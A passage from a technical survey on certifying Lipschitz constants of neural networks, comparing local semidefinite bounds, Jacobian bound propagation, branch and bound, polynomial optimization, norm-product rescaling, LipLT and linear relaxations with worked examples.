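−2(Δy₁ − Δx)² − 2(Δy₂ − Δx)² + (Δy₁ − Δy₂)² = −(Δy₁ + Δy₂ − 2Δx)²,

which is never positive. The matrix inequality therefore certifies a local constant of 0, the true value.

The slope intervals of smooth activations narrow gradually as the input region shrinks. If tanh replaces ReLU in the same network, the intervals on [2, 3] are about [0.001, 0.010] for the first neuron and [0.071, 0.420] for the second. The best certified bound is 0.419, compared with a true local constant of 0.410. With the global slope interval [0, 1] for both neurons, the bound would be 1.

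### Finding the ranges layer by layer

DeepSDP obtains the neurons' ranges by interval arithmetic. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, obtain them from the Lipschitz certificate itself, while it is being built. The input region is a ball of radius r around a point x_c, and the algorithm extends ECLipsE, which passes a matrix Mₖ from each layer to the next:

1. Run the network on x_c and record the input vᵢ that each neuron receives.
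2. At layer k, use Mₖ₋₁ to bound how fast the input of neuron i can change with the network's input. This sensitivity, sᵢ, is the square root of the i-th diagonal entry of Wᵏ⁻¹Mₖ₋₁⁻¹(Wᵏ⁻¹)ᵀ.
3. The neuron's input must lie between vᵢ − r·sᵢ and vᵢ + r·sᵢ. Narrow its slope interval accordingly.
4. Choose the layer's multipliers using the narrowed intervals, compute Mₖ and move on.

The sensitivities in the first layer depend only on the weights, and each later layer uses bounds that the algorithm has already established, so the argument is not circular.

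Sensitivities can give much narrower ranges than interval arithmetic. For f on [2, 3], interval arithmetic subtracts a number in [1, 2] from one in [3, 4] and concludes that f lies in [1, 3]. The local Lipschitz bound is 0, so f is constant and equals its value at the centre, 2. But interval arithmetic gives the narrower range in the two-neuron example of Kuang and colleagues. For x in [−1, 1], it shows that the second neuron's input is between −1,000,000 and 0, so the neuron is always off. The sensitivity range is symmetric around the value at x = 0, so it extends up to +1,000,000 and doesn't rule out the neuron switching on. Both ranges are valid, so one can use their intersection.

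If every neuron in a layer has α = β, the layer is affine over the region, and the algorithm merges its weight matrix with the next one. In the small network on [2, 3], the merged matrix is W¹W⁰ = 0. If only some neurons have α = β, their multipliers can grow without limit without changing the bound, and a solver may return numbers too large for stable arithmetic. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore optimize the other neurons' multipliers first, then set the multipliers of the neurons with α = β to a moderate multiple of the others' average.

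The paper's formula for tanh can set the upper limit on the derivative too low, because it uses the slope at whichever end of the range is closer to zero. On [−1, 2], this gives 0.42, but tanh has slope 1 at zero, so a bound based on 0.42 could be false. The paper's general rule, which takes the largest derivative over the whole range, is correct.

Of the three variants, Acc gives every neuron its own multiplier and solves a small semidefinite program per layer, while Fast uses one multiplier per layer. CF has a closed-form solution, but it first widens each interval to include 0, so the interval for a ReLU that is always on goes back to [0, 1] unless its whole layer is affine. The proof that every step has a solution requires α and β to have the same sign. ReLU, tanh and ELU meet this condition, but GELU and SiLU meet it only where the narrowed interval does not cross zero.

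Xu and Sivaranjani also prove that narrowing a slope interval never loosens the optimal bound from the full matrix inequality. The layer-by-layer algorithm does not always reach that optimum, so narrowing an interval might occasionally loosen the bound it computes.

### How the local bounds behave

The largest test networks had 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 ELU neurons with random weights, and the region was a ball of radius 1. LipSDP was too slow for these networks unless they were split into ten-layer pieces. On most of them, Acc, Fast, the original ECLipsE and the split LipSDP-Neuron gave similar bounds. Where the function was nearly flat over the ball, local information made the bound much smaller. With 40 layers of 100 neurons, the bound from Acc was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the bound from split LipSDP-Neuron, and with 60 layers of 120 neurons it was more than 10⁹ times smaller.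 These factors reflect both the use of local information and the looseness that splitting adds to the LipSDP-Neuron bound, which is global.

A second experiment used balls of decreasing radius and a network with 30 layers, 128 neurons in each hidden layer and leaky ReLU activations with slopes 0.01 and 1. The network's norm product is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while its gradient at the centre of the ball has norm 0.0015. As the radius fell from 5 to 1/3125, the bounds from all three variants decreased by many orders of magnitude. The bound from Acc dropped sharply at radius 1/25 and the one from Fast at 1/125, and both then approached the norm of the gradient. No valid bound can be below that norm, so these two bounds leave almost no room for improvement at such small radii.

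For a piecewise linear network, once the ball fits inside a single linear piece and the computed ranges are narrow enough to show this, every neuron has α = β and the bound equals the gradient norm exactly. More generally, Kuang and colleagues point out that local constants can be computed in polynomial time to any accuracy for small enough radii, whereas range propagation gives little information when the region is large.

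If a local Lipschitz bound L(ε) is valid on the ball of radius ε around an input with margin m, the certified radius is the smaller of ε and m/(√2 · L(ε)). A small ball gives a small L(ε) but caps the certified radius, so it makes sense to try several values of ε. Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight values between 1/256 and 1/2 on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The average certified radius was 6.14 times the one obtained from the norm product of 236. A global LipSDP bound would also have improved on the norm product, so not all of this gain comes from local information.

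That classifier had been trained with a penalty on the size of its derivatives. A second network with the same architecture but standard training had larger average local bounds over 20 inputs at every radius, and adversarial attacks on it succeeded more often. Both networks were at least 98% accurate.

A cheaper method splits each activation into a straight line and a remainder. If every neuron has slopes in [α, β], take the line with slope (α + β)/2. The remainder then has slopes of at most (β − α)/2 in size, so for one hidden layer

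L ≤ ((α + β)/2) · ‖W¹W⁰‖ + ((β − α)/2) · ‖W¹‖‖W⁰‖.

For ReLU over all inputs, this is the bound of Combettes and Pesquet. The second term shrinks as the slope intervals narrow, and the bound for the small network on [2, 3] is 0. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) develops this approach for local bounds and reports that it is more accurate than the norm product but less accurate than LipSDP. The paper also compares other slopes for the line, including β/2.

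### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

Narrowed slope intervals also give local bounds without a matrix inequality. Given an interval for every slope, one can work through the layers to compute an interval for every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives. RecurJac (Huan Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this recursively. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues (2022) use linear bound propagation, which keeps upper and lower bounds as linear functions for longer before reducing them to numbers.

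Treating the entries separately loses the connections between them. Consider

q(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

If d₁ and d₂ are the slopes of the two neurons, the gradient is (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂). Its entries lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1], so its Euclidean norm is at most √5, about 2.24. This bound is loose because the first entry is 2 only when both neurons are on, which makes the second entry 0. The true constant is 2, and LipSDP certifies it with T = 2I.

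The matrix inequality does better in this example, but entry-by-entry methods avoid semidefinite programming and suit the maximum norm, which Shi and colleagues use. Xu and Sivaranjani did not test RecurJac or Shi and colleagues' method, so their experiments do not show which approach is better on realistic networks.

### Splitting the region

Narrow ranges help most in small regions, so another option is to cut a large region into pieces and bound the Lipschitz constant on each. If the region is convex, the largest of these bounds is valid for the whole region, because a straight line between any two inputs stays within the pieces, and the network can't change faster than the largest bound in any of them.

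One cut can recover information that the slope constraints lose. The function

s(x) = max(x − 1, 0) − max(−x − 1, 0)

has slope 0 between −1 and 1 and slope 1 elsewhere, so L = 1. LipSDP gives 2, because it allows both neurons to be on at once. If we cut at zero, the second neuron is always off for x ≥ 0 and the first for x ≤ 0. The local bound is 1 on each side, and therefore L ≤ 1.

Branch and bound can compute the exact Lipschitz constant from bounds on parts of the input space. *ExLipBaB* (2026) does this for networks with piecewise linear activations, extending an earlier algorithm for ReLU networks. The algorithm keeps a list of polyhedral regions, each with an upper bound on the norm of the network's gradients there. It repeatedly splits the region with the largest upper bound, while tracking a lower bound on the constant for the whole problem. When the largest upper bound equals the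 lower bound, that value is the exact constant. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Jordan and Dimakis instead give a standard solver a mixed-integer program, in which each ReLU has a 0-or-1 variable indicating whether it is on. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024) use a formulation with quadratic constraints. These solvers also branch internally.

Semidefinite programs can supply the bounds inside such a search. Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler did something similar in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (October 2026). Kuang and colleagues describe their method as an exponential-time algorithm wrapped around the semidefinite program to reduce problems such as the missing biases. For bounds on outputs, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (2021) analyses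 where to cut the input set. The worst-case error of its relaxation grows with the largest absolute value that any input coordinate can take, which suggests cutting along that coordinate.

### Polynomial optimization

Polynomial constraints can also restore the biases without cutting the region. If a ReLU receives input z and has slope d, then

d(d − 1) = 0 and (2d − 1)z ≥ 0.

The first condition makes d either 0 or 1, and the second ties it to the sign of z. Since z includes the bias, these conditions rule out impossible combinations of slopes. For example, the two neurons in s(x) can't both be on, because that would require x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1.

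The Lipschitz constant then becomes the maximum of a polynomial subject to polynomial constraints. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, relax this problem to a sequence of semidefinite programs, for either global or local constants. The relaxations generalize the S-procedure by allowing the weights on the constraints to be sums of squares of polynomials instead of constants. Higher degrees give tighter bounds but larger programs. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) used polynomial optimization for differentiable activations, using the sparsity of the connections between neurons. In some of their tests, Chen and colleagues obtained better bounds in less time than the leading method based on linear programming.

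### The maximum norm

Researchers often measure image perturbations in the maximum norm, ‖Δx‖∞, which is the largest change to any pixel. A change of at most ε in each of d inputs has Euclidean length at most √d · ε, so multiplying a Euclidean bound by √d gives a bound for the maximum norm. The factor is 28 for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values.

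The conversion is exact only if the network is most sensitive to changing all inputs by the same amount. For example, a network that applies f to the first pixel of an MNIST image and ignores the rest has a constant of 1 in both norms, but the conversion gives 28.

A small change to LipSDP avoids this. Replace the block −ρI with −diag(μ₁, …, μ_d), where each μⱼ ≥ 0 is a separate unknown. The matrix inequality then proves

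‖Δf‖² ≤ μ₁(Δx₁)² + … + μ_d(Δx_d)² ≤ (μ₁ + … + μ_d) · ‖Δx‖∞²,

so the solver minimizes the sum of the μⱼ, and its square root is the Lipschitz bound. In the one-pixel example, μ₁ = 1 is enough and all the others can be zero. The conversion corresponds to setting every μⱼ to ρ, so the new bound is never worse.

For q(x₁, x₂) with T = tI, the Schur complement gives the conditions μ₁ ≥ t²/(t − 1) and μ₂ ≥ t, for t > 1. The smallest value of μ₁ + μ₂ is 3 + 2√2, at t = 1 + 1/√2, and its square root gives the bound 1 + √2. The table compares this bound with others on q in the maximum norm.

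| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| True constant | 2 |
| Semidefinite program for the maximum norm | 2.41 |
| Converted Euclidean LipSDP bound | 2.83 |
| Jacobian entry by entry | 3 |
| Product of the layers' constants in the maximum norm | 4 |

The bound in the last row replaces the spectral norm of each weight matrix with the largest sum of absolute values in any row of that matrix, then multiplies these sums together. Such closed-form bounds vary widely in quality. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compared several on ReLU networks that approximate x². For one construction of these networks, one bound grew linearly and the rest grew exponentially.

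For one hidden layer and a single output, there is a limit on how loose the semidefinite bound can be compared with the formal constant, the largest value that any slopes in [0, 1] can produce. In the maximum norm, the formal constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries:

max of Σᵢⱼ dᵢ wᵢ Wᵢⱼ tⱼ, over slopes dᵢ in [0, 1] and signs tⱼ = ±1,

where Wᵢⱼ are the entries of W⁰ and wᵢ those of W¹. The expression is linear in each dᵢ, so the maximum occurs with every dᵢ equal to 0 or 1. Writing dᵢ = (r₀ + rᵢ)/2 with r₀ = 1 and rᵢ = ±1 turns it into

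½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢ Wᵢⱼ tⱼ(r₀ + rᵢ).

Flipping all the signs at once leaves this unchanged, so r₀ may also be ±1. The problem is now to choose the signs tⱼ and rᵢ to maximize a sum of products, each containing one tⱼ and one rᵢ, which is NP-hard in general. The semidefinite relaxation replaces every sign with a unit vector and every product with an inner product. Its value equals that of the program with the unknowns μⱼ because the two are duals.

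Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that replacing signs with unit vectors in such a sum increases the maximum by at most a fixed factor, whatever the size of the matrix. The best possible factor in this result, known as Grothendieck's inequality, is unknown but is less than 1.783. The semidefinite bound is therefore less than 1.783 times the formal constant, a looser limit than the factor of √(π/2) that holds in the Euclidean norm. For q, the ratio of the semidefinite bound to the formal constant is 1.21.

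Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang introduced this relaxation in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) and applied it to the difference between two class scores. This is the gradient bound they later compared with their lifted relaxation. Wang, Prakriya and Jha connected Lipschitz estimation to Grothendieck's inequality in 2022. The argument does not extend directly to deeper networks, because a second hidden layer adds another group of slopes, so the sum contains products of three signs.

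## Comparison with products of spectral norms

The norm product remains the usual bound for large networks because it takes so little computation. One round of power iteration multiplies a vector by a weight matrix W and then by Wᵀ. For a convolutional layer, these two steps are an ordinary convolution and a transposed one, which can be computed without writing out W. With N rounds per layer, a network with ℓ hidden layers needs (ℓ + 1)(2N + 1) such multiplications. Fazlyab and colleagues (2023) used between 1 and 10 rounds during training. The weights change little from one training step to the next, so each computation can start from the previous step's vector.

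Kuang and colleagues prove that the product of spectral norms is exact for a layer of activations with a generic square weight matrix on one side only. With weight matrices on both sides, it can be too large because it assumes that the direction the first matrix stretches most is mapped to the direction the second stretches most. Kuang and colleagues cite resulting overestimates that range from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰, the latter for a random 100-layer network in the LipSDP paper.

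### Rescaling and monotonicity

LipSDP improves on the norm product in two ways, and a change of slope interval separates them. The norm product is valid for any activation with slopes between −1 and 1, so set α = −1 and β = 1 in the matrix inequality for one hidden layer. Then α + β = 0 and −2αβ = 2. The off-diagonal blocks vanish, which leaves two separate conditions:

2W⁰ᵀTW⁰ ⪯ ρI and W¹ᵀW¹ ⪯ 2T.

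Now let Λ be the positive diagonal matrix (2T)^(−1/2). The second condition becomes ‖W¹Λ‖ ≤ 1 and the first becomes ‖Λ⁻¹W⁰‖ ≤ √ρ. Multiplying Λ by a constant does not change the product of these two norms, so the best bound is

R = the smallest value of ‖W¹Λ‖ · ‖Λ⁻¹W⁰‖ over positive diagonal Λ

Without monotonicity, LipSDP gives the smallest product of spectral norms that can be reached by rescaling the hidden neurons with a positive diagonal matrix Λ (or the limit, if no Λ attains it). Choosing Λ = I gives the original norm product. Any other choice divides each neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same factor. This holds at any depth, with one diagonal matrix per hidden layer.

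The rescaled weights describe the same function for ReLU, but generally not for tanh. R is still a valid bound for tanh because the diagonal matrix D of the neurons' slopes commutes with Λ, so W¹DW⁰ = (W¹Λ)D(Λ⁻¹W⁰).

The rest of LipSDP's advantage comes from monotonicity, the fact that the slopes of ReLU and tanh are never negative. The identity

(Δz)² − (Δy)² = 2Δy(Δz − Δy) + (Δz − Δy)²

compares the two slope constraints. The left-hand side is nonnegative for slopes in [−1, 1], and the first term on the right is nonnegative for slopes in [0, 1]. Any certificate for the wider interval is therefore also a certificate for the narrower one, with a square to spare.

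For the network f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0), take Λ = diag(a, b). The rescaled product is

√(a² + b²) · √(1/a² + 1/b²) = √(2 + a²/b² + b²/a²),

which is never less than 2. Rescaling gains nothing here, and monotonicity takes the bound from 2 to 1. In the version of f whose first neuron has incoming weights ten times as large, rescaling reduces the bound from 10.1 to 2 and monotonicity again halves it.

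With one hidden layer, monotonicity can never do better than halve the bound. To see why, write Δy = (Δz + s)/2. The [0, 1] constraint then becomes

2Δy(Δz − Δy) = ((Δz)² − s²)/2,

which is a [−1, 1] constraint with s in place of Δy. A LipSDP certificate holds for every vector s, so it also holds for −s. Averaging the two versions cancels the cross terms and leaves a certificate for slopes in [−1, 1] with squared bound 4ρ. Hence R ≤ 2√ρ. Rescaling has no such limit, because a poorly scaled network can have an arbitrarily large norm product.

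### How much each contributes in a trained network

Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of rescaling on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, trained to at least 97% test accuracy. The product of spectral norms was 26.78. A standard optimizer searched over the 200 scale factors and lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, which also uses monotonicity, gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Kuang and colleagues conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the improvement from semidefinite programming.

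Rescaling accounts for 4.84 of the total reduction of 8.90, or 54%. But a certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, so ratios matter more than differences. By that measure the two contributions are almost equal, since rescaling divides the bound by 1.22 and the remaining step divides it by 1.23. ECLipsE can also end slightly above the LipSDP optimum, in which case monotonicity contributes slightly more than these figures show. The figure for rescaling is probably close to its optimum, because the logarithm of the product is a convex function of the logarithms of the scale factors. The optimizer can therefore stop too early, but it cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

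The comparison of running times is less informative, because ECLipsE is not the fastest way to use monotonicity. For similar MNIST networks with 200, 300 and 400 neurons per layer, the best closed-form bounds of Syed and Hu were 19.0, 18.4 and 18.9, compared with 19.7, 19.5 and 19.9 from ECLipsE-Fast. Kuang and colleagues did not include ECLipsE-Fast, which takes well under a second on networks of this size. It would probably have been faster than the 31-second search, and perhaps more accurate.

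They also report that the gap between the rescaled product and the semidefinite bounds almost disappears when an adaptive optimizer trains the network, but they give no figures. An even split on one network is weak evidence about trained networks in general, but it does show that someone who wants a better bound than the norm product should try rescaling before concluding that a semidefinite program is necessary.

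### The objection about biases

Neither rescaling nor monotonicity uses the biases. For example, if both hidden biases are 0, the small network is constant, but LipSDP still gives a bound of 1.

Kuang and colleagues extend this example to any even number d of hidden neurons. All incoming weights are 1, and the outgoing weights alternate between 1 and −1. The norm product is √d · √d = d, and LipSDP gives d/2. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and L = 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the network is the sum of d/2 copies of f, and L = d/2. LipSDP solves the same matrix inequality in both cases, so its bound is exact when the biases alternate, but the ratio of the bound to L is infinite when they are equal.

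Their tanh example adds d/2 copies of tanh(x) − tanh(x + t). This sum is constant for t = 0, but its slope at zero is about 0.29d for t = 1. With sine activations, the bounds cannot even use monotonicity, because the slopes fill the interval [−1, 1]. A sum of 2d sine neurons whose biases are successive multiples of π is constant, but the norm product and LipSDP both bound its Lipschitz constant by 2d.

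In these examples the ratio between the bound and the true constant is infinite with just two neurons, and only the absolute gap grows with width. The ratio can also grow with width. For example, the sum of m copies of f, each shifted 4 units further to the right than the last, is a staircase whose ramps never overlap, so L = 1. LipSDP gives m because it allows all the ramps to occur at the same place, and the norm product is 2m. Kuang and colleagues argue that such losses multiply from layer to layer, which makes the looseness exponential in depth.

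For one input and one hidden layer of ReLUs, it is easy to take the biases into account and compute L exactly, by sorting the kinks and finding the slope between each neighbouring pair. For deep ReLU networks, approximating L within a factor of 22/21 is NP-hard, even with a single input and every weight and bias equal to 0, ±1 or ±2. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves this by encoding instances of MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable logical clauses as possible, in such networks.

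The biases cause all of this difficulty. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every c > 0. With a single input, it therefore has only two linear pieces, and L is the larger of ‖f(1)‖ and ‖f(−1)‖. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bound can fully account for the biases in every network, so the objection applies to any efficient method, not only LipSDP.

One response is to use local bounds, in which the biases help determine which neurons can switch. On an interval that contains only one ramp of the staircase, every other neuron stays on or stays off, and the local bound is 1. Local information does not help when many neurons switch at the same place. If both biases of f are 0, the local bound on [−1, 1] is still 1, because either neuron can switch there. Splitting the interval at zero gives the correct value of 0 on each side.

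Another response is to train the network so that the bound becomes small. Kuang and colleagues motivate this with a deep linear network whose square weight matrices multiply to the identity, Wˡ⋯W⁰ = I. They prove that its norm product is 1 exactly when every weight matrix stretches all directions equally. For example, diag(10, 1) followed by diag(0.1, 1) is the identity, but its norm product is 10. Training can lower this to 1 without changing the function. Networks with more parameters than they need may offer similar freedom, but the linear model has no activations, so the proof does not establish whether training removes looseness caused by biases.

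In some cases it cannot. With one input and one output, R is the sum over the hidden neurons of |incoming weight × outgoing weight|. The slope of the staircase changes by 1 at each of its 2m kinks. For any choice of weights, the neurons that produce a kink together contribute at least 1 to R, so R is at least 2m and the LipSDP bound is at least m. Requiring the LipSDP bound to be at most 1 would therefore prevent every network with one hidden layer from representing the staircase, even though L = 1.

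Kuang and colleagues propose replacing each activation with a sine and a cosine. The identity sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x turns the biases into weights, so cancellations appear in the weight matrices. When trained with a penalty on the norm product, these networks often reached a lower training loss than architectures derived from LipSDP.

### LipLT

LipLT, from the 2023 paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, uses monotonicity without a semidefinite program. It extends to any depth the method of splitting each activation into a straight line and a remainder. The lines pass through the network as ordinary matrix products, and only the remainders need separate bounds. For two hidden layers and slopes in [0, 1], the calculation is

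- m₀ = ‖W⁰‖
- m₁ = ½‖W¹W⁰‖ + ½‖W¹‖m₀
- m₂ = ¼‖W²W¹W⁰‖ + ¼‖W²W¹‖m₀ + ½‖W²‖m₁

and m₂ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the result never exceeds the norm product. They also show that for slopes in [0, 1] it equals the bound of Combettes and Pesquet at any depth. But LipLT reuses the earlier values of mₖ and needs only about ℓ²/2 matrix norms instead of 2ˡ terms, so the same bound becomes practical for deep networks.

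Since some of the norms involve products of several matrices, the total is (2N + 1)(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2)(ℓ + 3)/6 multiplications by a weight matrix or its transpose. The last two factors appear in the paper as ℓ + 3 and ℓ + 5, which does not match the paper's own sum. With six hidden layers, the total is 12 times as many multiplications as for the norm product. A graphics processor can do many of these multiplications at once, and in the paper's tests the running time grew only linearly with depth.

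For f(f(x)), both W¹W⁰ and W²W¹ are zero, so m₀ = √2, m₁ = √2 and m₂ = 1. The bound m₂ equals the true constant, while ECLipsE-Fast gives 2 and the norm product gives 4. LipLT can improve on the norm product by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer, because one of its terms is the norm product divided by 2ˡ. The corresponding limit for ECLipsE-Fast is √2, but LipLT is not always tighter. For example, suppose a network has one hidden layer and a single output, whose weights point along a singular direction that W⁰ stretches by 1/√2 of its maximum. ECLipsE-Fast then gives 0.82 times the norm product, and LipLT gives 0.85.

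LipLT does not rescale neurons, so it gives 5.05 for the badly scaled version of the small network. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a refinement that optimizes a diagonal matrix for the remainders. With one hidden layer, its best value is

½‖W¹W⁰‖ + ½R.

The refined bound is 1 for both versions of the small network. The LipSDP bound is never larger than the refined bound, and never smaller than either ‖W¹W⁰‖ or R/2. The refined bound is therefore at most 1.5 times the LipSDP bound for any network with one hidden layer, and the two are equal if W¹W⁰ = 0.

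The choice of function to bound can matter more than the choice of method. Fazlyab and colleagues applied LipLT and the norm product to an MNIST classifier with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. For each pair of classes, they bounded the difference between the two classes' scores, either directly or as √2 times a bound for the whole network. The table gives averages over all pairs.

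| Method | √2 times the bound for the whole network | Difference bounded directly |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 2,760 | 266 |
| LipLT | 420 | 64 |

Bounding the difference directly reduces the norm product by a factor of 10, switching to LipLT reduces it by a factor of 6.6, and doing both reduces it by a factor of 43. Only the last layer depends on the pair of classes, so the pairs share most of the computation. But the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet form almost 20,000 pairs, and Fazlyab and colleagues used the norm product for the last layer on that dataset.

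They trained the MNIST network with a penalty based on LipLT, which may favour LipLT in the comparison. When they penalised the norm product instead in training a CIFAR-10 network, LipLT improved on the norm product only slightly. This supports Kuang and colleagues' view that training can tighten the norm product, although the resulting classifier was less accurate.

A local version in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* allows a different line for each neuron. If neuron i has slopes in [αᵢ, βᵢ] and its line has slope dᵢ, the bound for one hidden layer is

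‖W¹DW⁰‖ + ‖W¹‖ · ‖EW⁰‖,

where D has diagonal entries dᵢ and E has diagonal entries max(|βᵢ − dᵢ|, |dᵢ − αᵢ|). Setting D = 0 recovers the norm product for slopes in [0, 1]. The midpoint of each neuron's interval is not always the best choice. On [0, 2], the first neuron of the small network is always on and the second can switch, so the midpoints are 1 and 1/2. They give a bound of 1.21, while using 1/2 for both neurons gives the true value, 1.

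### Choosing a method by network size

The sizes below are those at which published tests have shown the methods to be practical.

| Method | Rescales individual neurons | Uses monotonicity | Main computation | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | no | no | one spectral norm per layer | any size, including large convolutional networks |
| Rescaled norm product | yes | no | search over one scale factor per neuron | small networks; tested with 200 hidden neurons |
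| LipLT | no | yes | about ℓ²/2 spectral norms | convolutional networks with up to about 15 layers |
| ECLipsE-Fast | no | yes | matrix operations, cubic in width | very deep networks, with up to about 1,000 neurons per layer |
| ECLipsE | yes | yes | one semidefinite program per layer | deep networks, with up to about 200 neurons per layer |
| LipDiff | yes | yes | repeated eigenvalue computations | shallow networks whose matrix has up to about 20,000 rows |
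| LipSDP-Neuron | yes | yes | one semidefinite program for the whole network | up to about 3,000 hidden neurons in one layer, or 20 layers of 100 |

The norm product and LipLT are the natural choices for a large convolutional network because they only require multiplying by the weight matrices and their transposes. LipSDP-Neuron is computationally feasible for a controller with a few hundred neurons, and the faster methods mainly help there when the bound has to be recomputed many times.

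## Comparison with linear relaxations

The main alternative to a semidefinite program for bounding outputs over a given input set is a linear relaxation, which encloses each activation function between straight lines. Linear relaxations need much less computation, and most practical verification uses them when every input may vary independently. Semidefinite programs can give far tighter bounds when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball, or when many neurons depend on the same inputs.

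### Intervals, triangles and backward propagation

Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. (Otherwise the ReLU is always on or always off and needs no relaxation.) Interval arithmetic keeps only the fact that the output y lies in [0, u]. The triangle relaxation also keeps the link between y and x:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The top edge joins the endpoints of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the largest output into a linear program. Each triangle depends on its own l and u, so one has to bound the input to every ReLU, layer by layer, before bounding the output.

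Solving two linear programs per neuron is slow. Most tools instead use backward bound propagation, which keeps just one line above each ReLU, the top edge, and one line below it, y ≥ αx for some α between 0 and 1. An upper bound on an output takes four steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations.
2. Replace each activation with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
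3. Substitute the layer's weights and biases, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's activations, and repeat until only the network's input x remains.
4. Maximize the resulting function gᵀx + h over the input set. For a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε, the maximum is gᵀx̂ + h plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

Take f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) on [−1.5, 1.5]. The neurons receive inputs in [−0.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 0.5]. The first activation has a positive weight, so its upper line (5/6)(x + 1.5) replaces it. The second has a negative weight, so α(x − 1) replaces it, and

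f(x) ≤ (5/6 − α)x + 5/4 + α.

The published methods differ in how they choose α. Fast-Lin makes the two lines parallel, which here gives α = 1/6 and a bound of 2.417. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, sets α to 1 if u exceeds −l and to 0 otherwise. Here that gives α = 0 and a bound of 2.5, no better than interval arithmetic. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient steps. The best value here is 5/6, which gives a bound of 25/12, or about 2.083, the same as the triangle's linear program. Every α gives a valid bound, so the optimizer can stop at any time.

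### One ReLU under the semidefinite relaxation

The lifted semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues replaces x and y with random quantities that satisfy the constraints on average. Write E for the average. The ReLU's equation becomes E[y(x − y)] = 0, and the input interval becomes E[(x − l)(u − x)] ≥ 0. Since

(2y − x)² = x² − 4y(x − y),

the averages of (2y − x)² and x² are equal. The square of an average is at most the average of the square, so

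(2E[y] − E[x])² ≤ E[x²] ≤ (l + u)E[x] − lu.

Writing x and y for the averages from here on, we get

y ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

A random x with 2y − x constant attains this limit. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the same curve geometrically, as the highest point on a circle.

The semidefinite relaxation's upper bound on y is a curve that meets the triangle's top edge at x = l and x = u. The curve is concave between these points, so it lies on or above the edge. The two coincide when l = −u, because the square root in the curve's formula is then constant. For any other interval, the semidefinite relaxation is looser on a single neuron. With l = −1, u = 3 and x = 0, it allows y up to 0.866, while the triangle allows y up to 0.75.

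On lopsided input intervals, the semidefinite relaxation of a ReLU can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic. For inputs in [−7, 1], its upper bound on the output y peaks at 4/3, at x = −1/3, while interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum of 1. This helps explain why Raghunathan and colleagues needed separate interval constraints on the hidden neurons.

For f on [−1.5, 1.5], the semidefinite relaxation reaches its upper limit when x averages 1. The second neuron's output can then average 0 while the first neuron's averages (2 + √5.25)/2, or about 2.146. The lower limits in the table follow from the symmetry f(−x) = 2 − f(x).

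| Method | Bound on the range of f |
|---|---|
| Exact | [0, 2] |
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| CROWN | [−0.5, 2.5] |
| Triangle, or α-CROWN | [−0.083, 2.083] |
| Basic semidefinite relaxation | [−0.146, 2.146] |
| The same with the triangles' top edges added | [−0.083, 2.083] |
| The same with DeepSDP's pair constraint | [0, 2] |

### Products between neurons

The semidefinite relaxation makes up for this when several neurons share inputs, because its matrix contains the average product of every two quantities. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the effect with two neurons whose sum is

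q(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

On the box where both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the largest value of q is 2. Each neuron's input ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangles' top edges are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. They add up to x₁ + 2, and the linear program gives 3. That would require treating both neurons as if their inputs could be as large as 2 at the same time. But

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4,

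so when one neuron's input is 2 in size, the other's is 0. The semidefinite program has access to this inequality and gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

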